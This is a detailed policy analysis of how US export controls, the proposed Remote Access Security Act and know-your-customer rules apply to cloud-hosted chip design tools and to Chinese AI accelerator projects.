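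The more serious objection is that the checks miss chips made in China. BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips whose production depends on US technology, but a Chinese foundry has little reason to help BIS keep accelerators from Chinese customers. The United States therefore restricts these foundries' access to equipment to try to limit what they can make, but those restrictions have not fully worked either. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to a penalty of about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC. It had sent or tried to send about $126 million of equipment through South Korea between 2020 and 2022.

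Defenders of foundry checks reply that a design can't train a model until someone manufactures the chip, usually in large numbers, and few factories can do that well. Richardson and Aarne offer some support. They argue that analysts credited EDA controls with damage that hardware controls had done, since every EDA restriction up to then had come with hardware restrictions. The 2019 measures against Huawei, for example, also cut it off from TSMC's factories. But losing the best foundry did not end Huawei's chip development. It had developed a 7-nanometer chip by 2023, and the question of how it did so prompted their article.

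The reply is convincing for chips that need TSMC or Samsung, because the accelerator can't be built as designed if the foundry refuses the order. It doesn't hold for a chip intended for SMIC. Cloud usage records could matter most for these chips, because no foreign foundry would receive the order and the designer might have obtained its EDA licenses through a shell company. A foreign cloud provider could then be the only outside company with current records of the work. It would still have to recognize the project from those records, and the designer could avoid detection this way by renting from a Chinese provider.

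## When remote access counts as an export

A cloud provider that notices a Chinese customer designing an accelerator might find that no export has taken place. US export rules mostly control things that move from one country or person to another, and an engineer working on a rented server may receive only images on a screen.

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), the act authorizes controls on the export, reexport and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology. "Technology" means information for developing, making or using a product, so it can include a circuit design. The act does not mention remote access.

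### Four acts that are easy to confuse

"Giving China access to EDA tools" can mean sending software abroad, releasing technology to a foreign national, letting someone use software that stays on a server, or renting out a computer. Export rules treat these acts differently.

Sending software abroad is an export, even by download, so an EDA vendor that lets an engineer in Shanghai download a routing tool has exported it to China. Sending a copy to Shanghai from a server in Singapore is a reexport, and US export rules still apply because they cover American items wherever they are. Whether the sender needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

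Export controls also cover license keys, which most EDA tools need to run. BIS clarified these controls in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A key now generally has the same export status as the software it unlocks, so a vendor that delivered a program before a restriction began can't freely send the key afterwards.

Releasing technology to a foreign national can be an export even if nothing leaves the United States. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that under this "deemed export" rule, a company needs a license to show technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States if it would need one to send the same material to that person's home country.

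Freshfields warns that remote access to controlled technology can count as an export to the user's country. Suppose the accelerator start-up is in Austin and employs a Chinese engineer on a work visa. The US controls on advanced AI chips also cover the associated technology, so the start-up may need a license before it shows her the RTL. Letting her use the routing tool is not a deemed export of the tool, because the deemed-export rule covers source code but not compiled programs. If she opens the RTL from Shanghai, the start-up may have exported the design to China even if the file stays on a server in Texas.

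Letting someone use software that stays on a server is generally not an export of the software. BIS took this position in a 2014 advisory opinion answering a question about a "cloud-based storefront", which people would now call software as a service (SaaS). An engineer in Shanghai could run a simulator in a web browser without receiving a copy, but if she downloaded the program, the opinion would no longer apply. A hosted tool can also display controlled technology, such as an American foundry's confidential design manual, and the opinion on software would not cover that.

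Two earlier BIS opinions dealt with renting out computing capacity. In 2009, BIS concluded that the provider is not the exporter when a customer uses that capacity to create technology and then downloads the result. If a design team in Munich lays out a chip on AWS machines in Virginia and downloads the layout, the team, not AWS, is responsible for any export. In 2011, BIS added that a cloud provider does not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data. AWS could therefore have a Chinese administrator maintain the disks that hold a customer's RTL without applying for a license.

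These opinions protect the start-up much less than they protect AWS. Latham & Watkins points out that all three answer questions about particular facts and concern the duties of providers, not users.

### Encrypted designs

In June 2016, BIS created an exemption for cloud users' encrypted data. Sending, taking or storing technology or source code is not an export if the material is unclassified, has end-to-end encryption that meets a US government standard or is equally effective, and is not intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Under these terms, the start-up could store old layouts in Frankfurt without working out whether each file needs a license.

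The start-up exports the files later, when it gives someone abroad the means to read them. Sharing a password or decryption key is enough, and Latham & Watkins notes that even sharing a file's location can count.

The exemption is less useful for daily design work. It covers sending, taking and storing data but does not mention computing with it, and EDA tools need the data unencrypted. A company that runs the tool on a foreign server therefore can't safely assume that the exemption applies. Encryption with provider-managed keys probably doesn't qualify even for storage, because end-to-end encryption requires that no third party have the means to decrypt the data.

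### Controls on EDA software

In August 2022, BIS added EDA software for gate-all-around transistors to its control list. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides, while in the older fin-shaped type it covers only three. The control applies to tools specially designed to turn RTL into a layout for such chips, or to optimize their power or timing.

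TSMC introduced gate-all-around transistors with its 2-nanometer process and Samsung with its 3-nanometer process, so a Chinese company designing an accelerator for a 5- or 7-nanometer process doesn't need the controlled software, however powerful the chip is.

The Entity List instead restricts exports to particular recipients. A vendor may need a license to send a listed company an old simulator that most other Chinese customers could buy without one. Cadence broke this kind of restriction when it supplied the National University of Defense Technology.

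In December 2024, BIS published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) with further changes to the Entity List. BIS also began to require a license for EDA software when the supplier knows that the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for manufacture in China or another arms-embargoed country. This is probably the most relevant EDA control for an accelerator that SMIC will make, because it depends on the planned chip and factory rather than the transistor type.

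In May 2025, BIS went much further for a few weeks. It can require a license for particular exports by writing to a company individually, and it sent such letters to the three large EDA vendors. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* (2025) reports that the vendors had so little guidance about what was still allowed that they essentially stopped all their activities in China. BIS withdrew the letters in July as part of a bargain over rare-earth minerals, and Synopsys then began restoring its Chinese customers' access.

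Tom's Hardware was not sure whether the government had also lifted older EDA restrictions. It probably had not, because Synopsys referred only to the restrictions in the government's May letter, and withdrawing a letter does not repeal a regulation or remove a company from the Entity List.

The vendors' reaction also shows that the 2014 opinion might help little in practice. Cadence said its letter required a license for exports, so a vendor could have argued that hosted use without a download was still legal, but few companies would want to test that argument against the agency that had just written to them.

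A similar question arose in 2026. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a license to export two of its AI models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States, which does not clearly include letting someone use it over the internet. Anthropic shut down access to the models anyway. IAPS infers that the company thought the letter covered remote use, but doubts that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the authority to restrict it.

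### The 2026 exception for advanced chips

In November 2026, BIS made a large exception to its older position on rented computers. BIS (2026) described the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. But the rule doesn't define "remote access", and it regulates shipments of the hardware. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will give more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country, or Macau.

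The license requirement can also arise after the chips arrive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move. This applies to whoever holds the hardware, including a data center operator that had no part in importing it, and American-owned data centers are not exempt.

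WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of this. BIS had advised for years that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had supported a bill, which has not become law, to give it authority over remote access. BIS can reply that the rule regulates chips, which it clearly may control, and that a data center is one possible use for them. This argument is stronger for a new shipment than for chips that have been in the same building for two years.

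Chip design on ordinary processors does not count toward that total, but running EDA tools on GPUs can. The main exemption covers systems that recommend products or content, so a Chinese chip designer's circuit simulations on 800 H100s would count just as a company's language model training would.

Even a small user could push total usage over the threshold because, on WilmerHale's reading, BIS adds up the access that all the relevant companies receive at one data center or several linked ones. If Chinese AI companies already used 700 H100s there and a chip designer rented another 64, the total would be 764 × 16,000 = 12.2 million TPP, just over the threshold.

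### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill that BIS supported is the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

A narrower Senate bill, S. 3519, dates from December 2025. In July 2026, Freshfields reported that it was still awaiting a vote and suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. As of November 18, it had not become law, according to WilmerHale. Both bills will lapse if they are not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

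The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* and the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) differ mainly in the definitions they would add to the 2018 law.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including companies with a parent headquartered there |
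| Type of access | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States and other than where the item is |
| Required finding by the Secretary of Commerce | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" through software |
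| User's state of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | Not specified |
| Duration | Permanent | 10 years |

Only the House text clearly covers EDA tools offered as SaaS. An EDA tool is an item under US jurisdiction, and an engineer who runs it in a web browser accesses it through a network connection. Baker McKenzie also reads the House definition as covering both SaaS and IaaS, and IAPS mentions EDA software among the items the legislation could affect.

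The Senate bill borrows Mell and Grance's definition of IaaS, which hosted EDA doesn't meet because its customers don't control the operating system or the programs. When a vendor runs its service on rented infrastructure, the vendor is the infrastructure customer, and an American vendor is not on the bill's list of users. A vendor could argue that its own customers still reach the tool "through" IaaS, but that reading would make nearly every SaaS product IaaS and leave the limit with little meaning.

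The limit to items on the Commerce Control List excludes few EDA tools, because ordinary EDA tools are generally on the list too. They are in a category with much lighter restrictions than the gate-all-around software.

IAPS recommends adding platform as a service (PaaS) to the Senate bill, because otherwise a Chinese company could train an AI model on a managed platform without being covered by the law. IAPS's proposed wording focuses on services for developing and running AI models, so it would probably still not cover a hosted routing tool.

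Some supporters have described the bills inaccurately. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner told members that remote access meant access through cloud infrastructure by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That is the Senate bill's definition, and the House was about to vote on a much broader one. His words closely match a statement on the Senate bill that Senator Dave McCormick's office had published a month earlier, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

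McCormick's office argues that if the United States can forbid the export of a technology, it should also be able to control remote access to it. That principle applies to EDA tools as well as chips, so it doesn't justify limiting the Senate bill to IaaS. A better argument for the limit is that a bill covering SaaS would also reach accounting programs and email. IAPS warns against giving the executive branch sweeping power over such ordinary software.

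Neither bill would restrict anything until BIS wrote rules naming the items, the users and the license requirements. BIS would also need the Secretary's finding of risk, which would be harder to make for chip design under the Senate text. That text gives three groups of examples: training dangerous AI models, using tools for offensive cyber operations and conducting abusive surveillance. The words "such as" allow for others, but the danger from a chip design usually comes once someone has manufactured the chip and put it to use.

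### What a company has to know

Many export controls apply only if a company has "knowledge" of a fact, such as who will use an item or what they will use it for. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, not just certainty. Under BIS's definition, the agency can infer such awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or willfully avoids learning them.

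Critics of a knowledge standard argue that it rewards providers for not investigating their customers, since a provider that never investigates never learns anything that would require it to act.

BIS has long warned companies against "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that reaches them in the normal course of business, for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy does not protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. A cloud provider that ordered its support engineers to delete any ticket mentioning a chip's purpose could face liability and a heavier penalty if those tickets concerned a controlled transaction.

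But much of the critics' argument is consistent with the same guidance, which creates no general duty to investigate. Without red flags (suspicious circumstances) or a specific rule requiring an inquiry, an exporter can accept what a customer tells it. Deleting a revealing support ticket is self-blinding, but a provider probably doesn't self-blind by failing to build a program that searches usage records for accelerator developers.

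A provider that built such a test could make its legal position worse. In the earlier test of all customers, a flag was right 0.6 percent of the time, which is clearly not awareness of a high probability. But a flag that is right 74 percent of the time, as in the test of known chip designers, could well amount to knowledge. A more accurate test would therefore increase the provider's legal risk, while a competitor without a test would have no flags to explain.

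At present, this incentive has little effect on the rental of ordinary processors. A provider's knowledge matters only where an export control depends on it, and under the 2009 opinion such a rental is normally not an export. But Baker McKenzie describes 2025 guidance in which BIS warned companies about providing access to advanced chips for training AI models when this could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Freshfields adds that American citizens and companies may need a license to support certain activities even if they export nothing.

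EDA vendors already have an incentive not to ask where a chip will be made. The December 2024 control on software for advanced chips applies when the vendor knows that the chip will be made in China, so a salesperson who asks which foundry the customer will use may lose the sale because of the answer. Vendors often find out anyway, because the customer needs a tool certified for a particular foundry's process or sends a support engineer an error message that names it.

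BIS's November 2026 rule partly removed the advantage suppliers could gain from not knowing how their products are used. If a foreign data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight. National Law Review describes the missing information more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. On either reading, a supplier of advanced chips gains nothing by accepting a non-answer. The presumption does not cover EDA software.

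The House bill's reference to negligence may not change much for providers. As worded, it describes the foreign user's access, so the standard would apply to the user's negligence. If BIS instead applied it to the provider, failing to look could itself be a violation. The bill does not change the state of mind required for criminal penalties.

IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill would not require providers to look for misuse.

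### A Chinese firm on a server in Singapore

Suppose a chip company that is headquartered in Shenzhen and not on the Entity List wants to use an American routing tool for gate-all-around transistors. Its engineers work from Shenzhen, and the tool runs on ordinary processors in Singapore that belong to an American cloud provider. The company could rent the machines in its own account and install the tool, or the EDA vendor could run the tool and the engineers could log in.

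| | Own account (IaaS) | Vendor's hosted service (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | The vendor probably needs a license to supply the tool; the cloud provider needs none to rent out the server | Probably no license for use without a download |
| House bill | BIS could require a license for access to the tool | BIS could require a license for access to the tool |
| Senate bill | BIS could require a license if it found a demonstrated risk | Probably outside the bill |

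If the company uses its own cloud account, it needs a copy of the tool and a license key. A vendor that sends either one to Shenzhen exports a controlled item to China. If the vendor sends both directly to the server in Singapore, the destination is less clear, but the vendor would still be supplying controlled software to a Chinese end user and might also need an export license for Singapore. The vendor knows where the software is going and who will use it, because the Chinese company holds the software license.

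The cloud provider only rents out computers. The November 2026 rule doesn't change this, since the machines contain no advanced AI chips. When the engineers download the finished layout to Shenzhen, the 2009 opinion makes them, not the provider, responsible for any export.

In the hosted service, the tool stays in Singapore and the engineers receive only images and results, so the 2014 opinion applies. The vendor still exported the tool when it installed it there, and would need any license required for exports to Singapore. BIS might also ask whom the vendor installed it for.

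BIS made that kind of argument about chips in November 2026. It claimed that an older control on advanced hardware exported "for an entity" headquartered in China had always covered hardware in a data center where such a company had remote use of more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The claims also concern hardware, so they don't directly apply to EDA tools. But a vendor that set up a server in Singapore for one Chinese customer would have more reason to worry than a vendor with 30 customers from many countries.

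Under the House bill, BIS could require a license in both arrangements. The hosted service would be fairly easy to regulate, because the vendor knows the customer, the tool and the hours of use. If the company runs the tool in its own cloud account, BIS would have to decide who was providing access to it. The vendor's part ended when it delivered the software, and the cloud provider supplies the machine but may not know what its customer has installed on it.

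The Senate bill would therefore cover the company when it runs the software in its own cloud account, where the cloud provider knows least about the software, but not when it uses the hosted service, where the vendor knows nearly everything. The company could avoid the bill by switching to the hosted service, and current law already gives it a reason to do so. It could also send its engineers to an office in California, because the Senate definition, unlike the House one, covers only users outside the United States.

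Neither bill clearly covers a company that hires a contract design house and never logs in to the design software itself. If engineers in Taiwan run the software and send only progress reports to Shenzhen, the Chinese company benefits from the software without accessing it. Sending the finished layout to Shenzhen could still be an export of technology if the layout is under US jurisdiction, but the design house can send it straight to the foundry instead.

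## Know-your-customer rules applied to chip design

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to ask who is behind the firms it serves. Without such a check, export controls can't stop a company in Shenzhen that rents machines through a firm in another country.

### Four duties

People use "KYC" for four different duties, each more demanding than the last:

- Identify the customer: collect a name, an address and a means of payment, and check them against documents such as a company registration.
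- Find the beneficial owner: establish which person or body ultimately owns or controls the customer.
- Ask for the purpose and check it: find out what the customer is doing and whether its behavior fits its answer.
- Report or refuse: tell the government about the customer, or turn it away.

A provider can check a customer's registration papers in minutes. Tracing the customer's owner may require records from several countries, and checking the customer's purpose requires staff who understand the work. These checks may achieve little unless the provider is also willing to refuse customers and lose the revenue. For example, Cadence's sales staff in China knew exactly which university they were supplying and continued to sell to it.

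### The January 2024 proposal

The US government has proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud providers, mainly out of concern about hackers who rented American machines, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could trace the attacks. In January 2021, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to make American infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers verify their foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, added a requirement to report the training of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two in one proposed rule.

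Providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. According to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Providers would also have had to check customers who claimed to be American, since a foreign customer could otherwise avoid the rule by lying.

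The proposal required providers to report any transaction that they knew a foreign customer could use to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. This was an exception, since the proposal did not generally make providers ask customers what they were doing.

Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) describes procedures for refusing, restricting or closing accounts that a provider could not verify. *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024) adds that providers would have had to keep records for two years. The Commerce Department could also have ordered providers to block or limit accounts from a particular country or person, but only because of malicious cyber activity. Designing an accelerator isn't malicious cyber activity, so a provider that discovered such a project would have had nothing to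 report under this rule and no order to refuse the customer.

The proposal would probably not have covered hosted chip design tools. It applied to services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", and a routing tool that an EDA vendor runs for its customers is predefined. It did cover proxy services and domain name resolution, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

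The proposal never became law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and it appears never to have been formally withdrawn. A 2026 Federal Register notice records that President Trump revoked the order on AI training on January 20, 2025. The notice also extends the national emergency behind the 2021 order for another year, so the Commerce Department could still finish the identity rules.

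### KYC duties in force

American cloud providers have no general know-your-customer duty when they rent out ordinary processors. They may not deal with people under US sanctions, which gives them a reason to screen customers' names. The specific duties now in force concern advanced AI chips.

Under BIS's November 2026 rule, anyone who supplies such chips to a foreign data center has to find out whether the data center will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Jones Day explains that the supplier must ask whether the data center's customers are based in, or owned from, China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data center's checks, including those on indirect ownership, according to National Law Review. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to get a license if they want to continue.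 The rule apparently doesn't cover data centers in the United States.

BIS has also attached KYC conditions to some licenses for selling chips to China. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200. The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures, and the buyer must keep military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list every planned IaaS user that is located, or has its ultimate parent, in China or seven other places. BIS expected the rule to lead to about 100 extra license applications a year, so these conditions probably affect few data centers.

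If a Shenzhen start-up rented some of these H200s to test software for its accelerator, the exporter would have to put the start-up on its list. If the start-up also rented a thousand ordinary servers in the same building for simulation and layout, those servers would not trigger any of these conditions. Nobody would have to ask in either case whether the start-up was designing a chip.

| Duty | January 2024 proposal | In force for cloud providers |
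|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Yes, if foreign | For foreign data centers with advanced AI chips |
| Find the beneficial owner | Yes | For the same data centers, to find Chinese and other embargoed owners |
| Ask for and check the purpose | Only for large AI training | Under some chip licenses, for military and weapons uses |
| Report or refuse | Refuse unverified accounts; report large AI training | Get a license above 12 million TPP; block barred users |

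The only KYC form for chip designers is the one in the January 2025 foundry rule, which doesn't apply to cloud providers.

### Schemes written for AI training

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed stricter rules for cloud providers, though they were concerned with AI development rather than chip design. The US government would require providers to run bank-style checks on customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage in renting out computing power over selling chips, because a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once sold.

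Heim and colleagues propose two further roles for providers. As verifiers, providers would check a customer's identity and some facts about its work, such as whether it had reported a training run above the legal threshold or had a license for a model that needed one. As enforcers, they would refuse computing power to an unlicensed developer or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm. The paper compares these roles to those of airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding. Heim and colleagues would also extend the checks to American customers who rent at the same scale.

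Neither scheme transfers easily to chip design. A training threshold excludes nearly all of a provider's customers, and it would exclude chip designers too, because their ordinary processors fall thousands of times below it. Providers would also have no license to check, because US law restricts exports of design tools, technology and finished chips but doesn't require a company to get permission simply to design an accelerator. Before requiring providers to verify chip projects, lawmakers would have to specify what makes a project unacceptable.

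Suspending cloud access would also do less harm to a chip designer, who can move to another provider, than to an AI developer, who might be unable to find another 60,000 advanced chips.

### The case for a chip-design duty

To justify making cloud providers look for accelerator projects, a supporter has to defend five premises:

1. The accelerator projects that worry governments run on clouds within the rule's reach.
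2. Providers can identify the customer or recognize the work.
3. What they find adds to what EDA vendors and foundries already know.
4. Evading the rule would cost a project more than it saves.
5. The loss of confidentiality and foreign business is acceptable.

Little public evidence supports the claim about where these projects run. Neither the Cadence case nor the Sophgo case is known to have involved rented machines.

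Some Chinese companies rent computing power abroad to use chips that export controls keep them from buying. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 similar chips. Chip design, however, mostly needs ordinary processors, which Chinese clouds also rent out.

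The premise is more plausible for a new company outside China that owns no servers and wants to use a TSMC process, because the foundry's certified environments run on American clouds. However, companies that commented on the plans for the IaaS rule argued that it should exempt American providers' foreign subsidiaries. If a future rule did so, an accelerator developer could avoid the checks by signing with an American provider's Singapore subsidiary.

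Providers can identify a company much more easily than an activity, and a KYC duty would improve on what they do now. The same commenters told the Commerce Department that providers had no uniform set of data to collect before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. An owner could still stay hidden under the 25 percent test. If five funds each own 20 percent of a start-up, none reaches the limit, and the provider will find an owner only if somebody exercises substantial control, which may depend on a private contract.

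A chain of companies can have the same effect. If a Chinese investor owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the start-up, the investor's indirect stake is 24 percent. The proposed definition also covered only individuals, so a state-owned parent might have no beneficial owner by shareholding, although the provider could still look for whoever controlled it.

Ownership matters even more if being owned by a listed company is enough to trigger a license requirement. In 2025, BIS extended many of its controls to affiliates of listed companies, including majority-owned subsidiaries. It then suspended the change until November 9, 2026, or later if it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). While the change is in force, a company that has never appeared on the Entity List can face the same restrictions as its parent, and a supplier that checks only names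 would miss this.

Cloud providers would find it much harder to recognize accelerator design from usage records than to check a customer's identity and ownership, because accelerators resemble other large chips and monitoring can raise false alarms. A know-your-customer duty is therefore more likely to work if it is based on identity and ownership than if it relies on usage records.

The extra information from a cloud provider would matter only in some cases. Even if the provider noticed a project a year before tape-out, the EDA vendor would usually have signed a contract with the customer by then, and a foundry might already have approved the customer for a design kit.

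A cloud provider can have evidence that the software vendor lacks when a customer deceives the vendor. Suppose a firm in Malaysia buys a genuine license and installs the tool in its own cloud account, but most of the engineers log in from Shenzhen. The vendor may know only about the Malaysian office, while the provider has the engineers' login addresses. This evidence matters most if SMIC will manufacture the chip, because no foreign foundry will see the design. The engineers can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. But if they forget to use it even once, a provider that keeps its login records can find the mistake later.

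### The price of evasion and compliance

A rule on cloud providers would probably be easy to evade. According to Tan, customers can conceal their owners behind shell companies, mask their location with VPNs or spread workloads over several data centers. In 2021, some companies commented to the Commerce Department that identity checks would be ineffective because hackers already knew how to avoid them. A well-funded chip company could probably avoid them too.

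The authorities also have few people to catch evaders. Richardson and Aarne quote a CSIS report that the main databases BIS staff use to spot suspicious activity "crash routinely". They also describe Huawei's attempt at a joint development project with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, which would have given Huawei access to EDA licenses. The attempt failed and journalists reported it, so intermediaries don't always work. But Huawei is very large and STMicroelectronics is well known, and a start-up with a bland name would attract much less attention.

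A chip company can also stop renting cloud servers and buy its own. If it needs 10,000 processor cores and buys servers with 20 cores each, as in AWS's simulation example, it needs 500 servers, which cost $5 million at an assumed $10,000 each. That is about 0.7 percent of the $725 million projected cost of designing a 2-nanometer chip. Even if electricity, storage and staff tripled the bill, it would be about 2 percent. The company could no longer rent thousands of extra cores before tape-out, and its schedule might slip by weeks, but that is seldom a reason to abandon an accelerator.

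A supporter of the duty can reply that it doesn't have to stop every project to be useful. Heim and colleagues point out that records help investigators identify who was responsible afterwards. A customer that names a false owner also leaves a document that a prosecutor can use, and some people will not sign one. This is a good argument for keeping records, but a weaker one for expecting providers to catch projects in progress.

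The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* that BIS would need seven more employees to run controls on remote access under the House bill, at a cost of $9 million between 2025 and 2030. It expects private companies' compliance costs and lost revenue to exceed $206 million, the threshold for a major mandate on business under US law. The bill covers far more than chip design, so a duty limited to chip design would cost less. But these figures suggest that companies would pay most of the cost, and that seven people could not check much of what providers sent them.

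Tan warns that such costs may push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips, and that other countries may resent American rules for infrastructure within their borders. Heim and colleagues likewise say that oversight needs support from many countries, because customers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. For example, a chip designer in Singapore who doesn't want to answer an American provider's questions can rent similar machines from a Chinese provider.

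That would also deprive the United States of information. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, its agencies can obtain data about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and Tan argues that Chinese access to American clouds may therefore let them observe Chinese AI work. The same could be true of Chinese chip projects. Nobody outside the agencies knows how much they learn this way, so it's hard to judge how important this loss would be.

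How much confidentiality a customer loses depends mainly on what it must disclose. An owner's name does not reveal a chip's architecture, but a truthful statement of a project's purpose might tell Amazon, Google or Microsoft that a future competitor is designing an inference accelerator, possibly years before its launch. Many start-ups would find that hard to accept, even with a promise that only compliance staff would read the statement. Identity and ownership checks are therefore much easier to justify than a duty to disclose each project.

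### Supplying EDA only through the cloud

Richardson and Aarne report a more radical idea from other analysts, who suggest that vendors keep electronic design automation (EDA) software on servers and let customers use it only over a network, after stricter know-your-customer checks. Vendors usually supply the software as a download, and once a customer has a copy, the vendor has limited control over who uses it.

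The main gain would be visibility, since the operator might notice that several companies were sharing one license, or that a customer with an office in Malaysia did most of its work from China. The operator could also cut off a customer in the middle of a project instead of waiting for a license to expire. In a hosted service, the EDA vendor would see much more of customers' activity than the company that owned the machines, although Richardson and Aarne say that cloud providers would see it.

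A semiconductor expert told Richardson and Aarne that this would not be enough, because a determined customer could use fake identity documents and a VPN, or set up an intermediary to sign the contract. The expert thought the scheme would also need measures such as on-site audits. That seems right, since an auditor who visited the office in Malaysia could find that it had only three desks, which login records could not prove.

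Richardson and Aarne think the burden would be much smaller if the scheme covered only software for gate-all-around transistors. When they wrote, Samsung was the only company with a working gate-all-around process, and it was struggling to find customers. TSMC now uses such transistors too, so the narrower scheme would affect many more designers, and it would still not cover accelerators designed for older processes.

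Using a hosted tool is generally not an export. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the November 2026 rule narrowed this position but did not abolish it. Moving every EDA tool to the cloud could therefore free some Chinese customers from a license requirement, unless Congress first passed a law like the House version of the Remote Access Security Act.

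Companies that keep their designs on their own computers would bear most of the cost. Take a company with 100,000 cores that are busy 40 percent of the time, as Intel's were on average. If it rented the same computing at an assumed five cents per core-hour, it would pay:

100,000 × 0.4 × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $17.5 million a year

The company would save some money on electricity and new servers, but it would already have paid for the old ones. A company that designs several advanced chips a year would dislike this bill but could afford it.

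Losing control of the design could be worse, because the company's RTL, layouts and foundry kit would all have to sit on machines that the vendor runs or rents. Some companies have stayed off the cloud to avoid this. A failure at one vendor could also stop work at hundreds of customers, even in the week before tape-out. A company doing military work might have no acceptable place to put its files. Emulators would need separate treatment because customers install this hardware on their own premises.

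The scheme would also be slow to affect the companies it was aimed at, which could still be using their existing copies after honest companies had moved their designs. A customer with a three-year license could keep using its copy until the license ran out. Richardson and Aarne mention that the chip company InnoGrit hacked Synopsys license keys, so some copies could remain useful for longer.

A narrower version would require a hosted tool only for new customers whose ownership the vendor couldn't verify. Established companies could keep their copies, so most of the industry would be unaffected. The vendor would still have to decide which ownership documents to trust, and export rules would still have to cover hosted use.

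### A Singapore firm with undisclosed backers

A hypothetical chip design firm registered in Singapore three months ago. It has 40 engineers and money from two holding companies that don't publish their owners. It rents ordinary processors in Singapore from an American provider, has licenses from an American EDA vendor and is designing an accelerator with a TPP of 16,000.

This firm's money could come from a wealthy family that values its privacy, or from a Chinese chip company on the Entity List that wants to make the accelerator at TSMC if it can and at SMIC if it can't. A useful rule should distinguish between the two cases without ruining an innocent firm.

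| Option | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks only | False names and listed companies that use their own | The hidden backer | Small, though spread over many customers |
| Declared purpose above a spending level | Careless lies and admitted accelerator projects | Consistent lies and split accounts | Staff time and commercial secrets |
| Warning signs shared between provider, vendor and foundry | Stories that don't match | Projects split between unconnected companies | Confidentiality and false suspicion |
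| Duty on the foundry alone | Orders from TSMC or Samsung | Chips made at SMIC | Delay for honest designers |
| Duty on the EDA vendor alone | Hidden owners among its direct customers | Design houses' clients, pirated tools | Lost sales |

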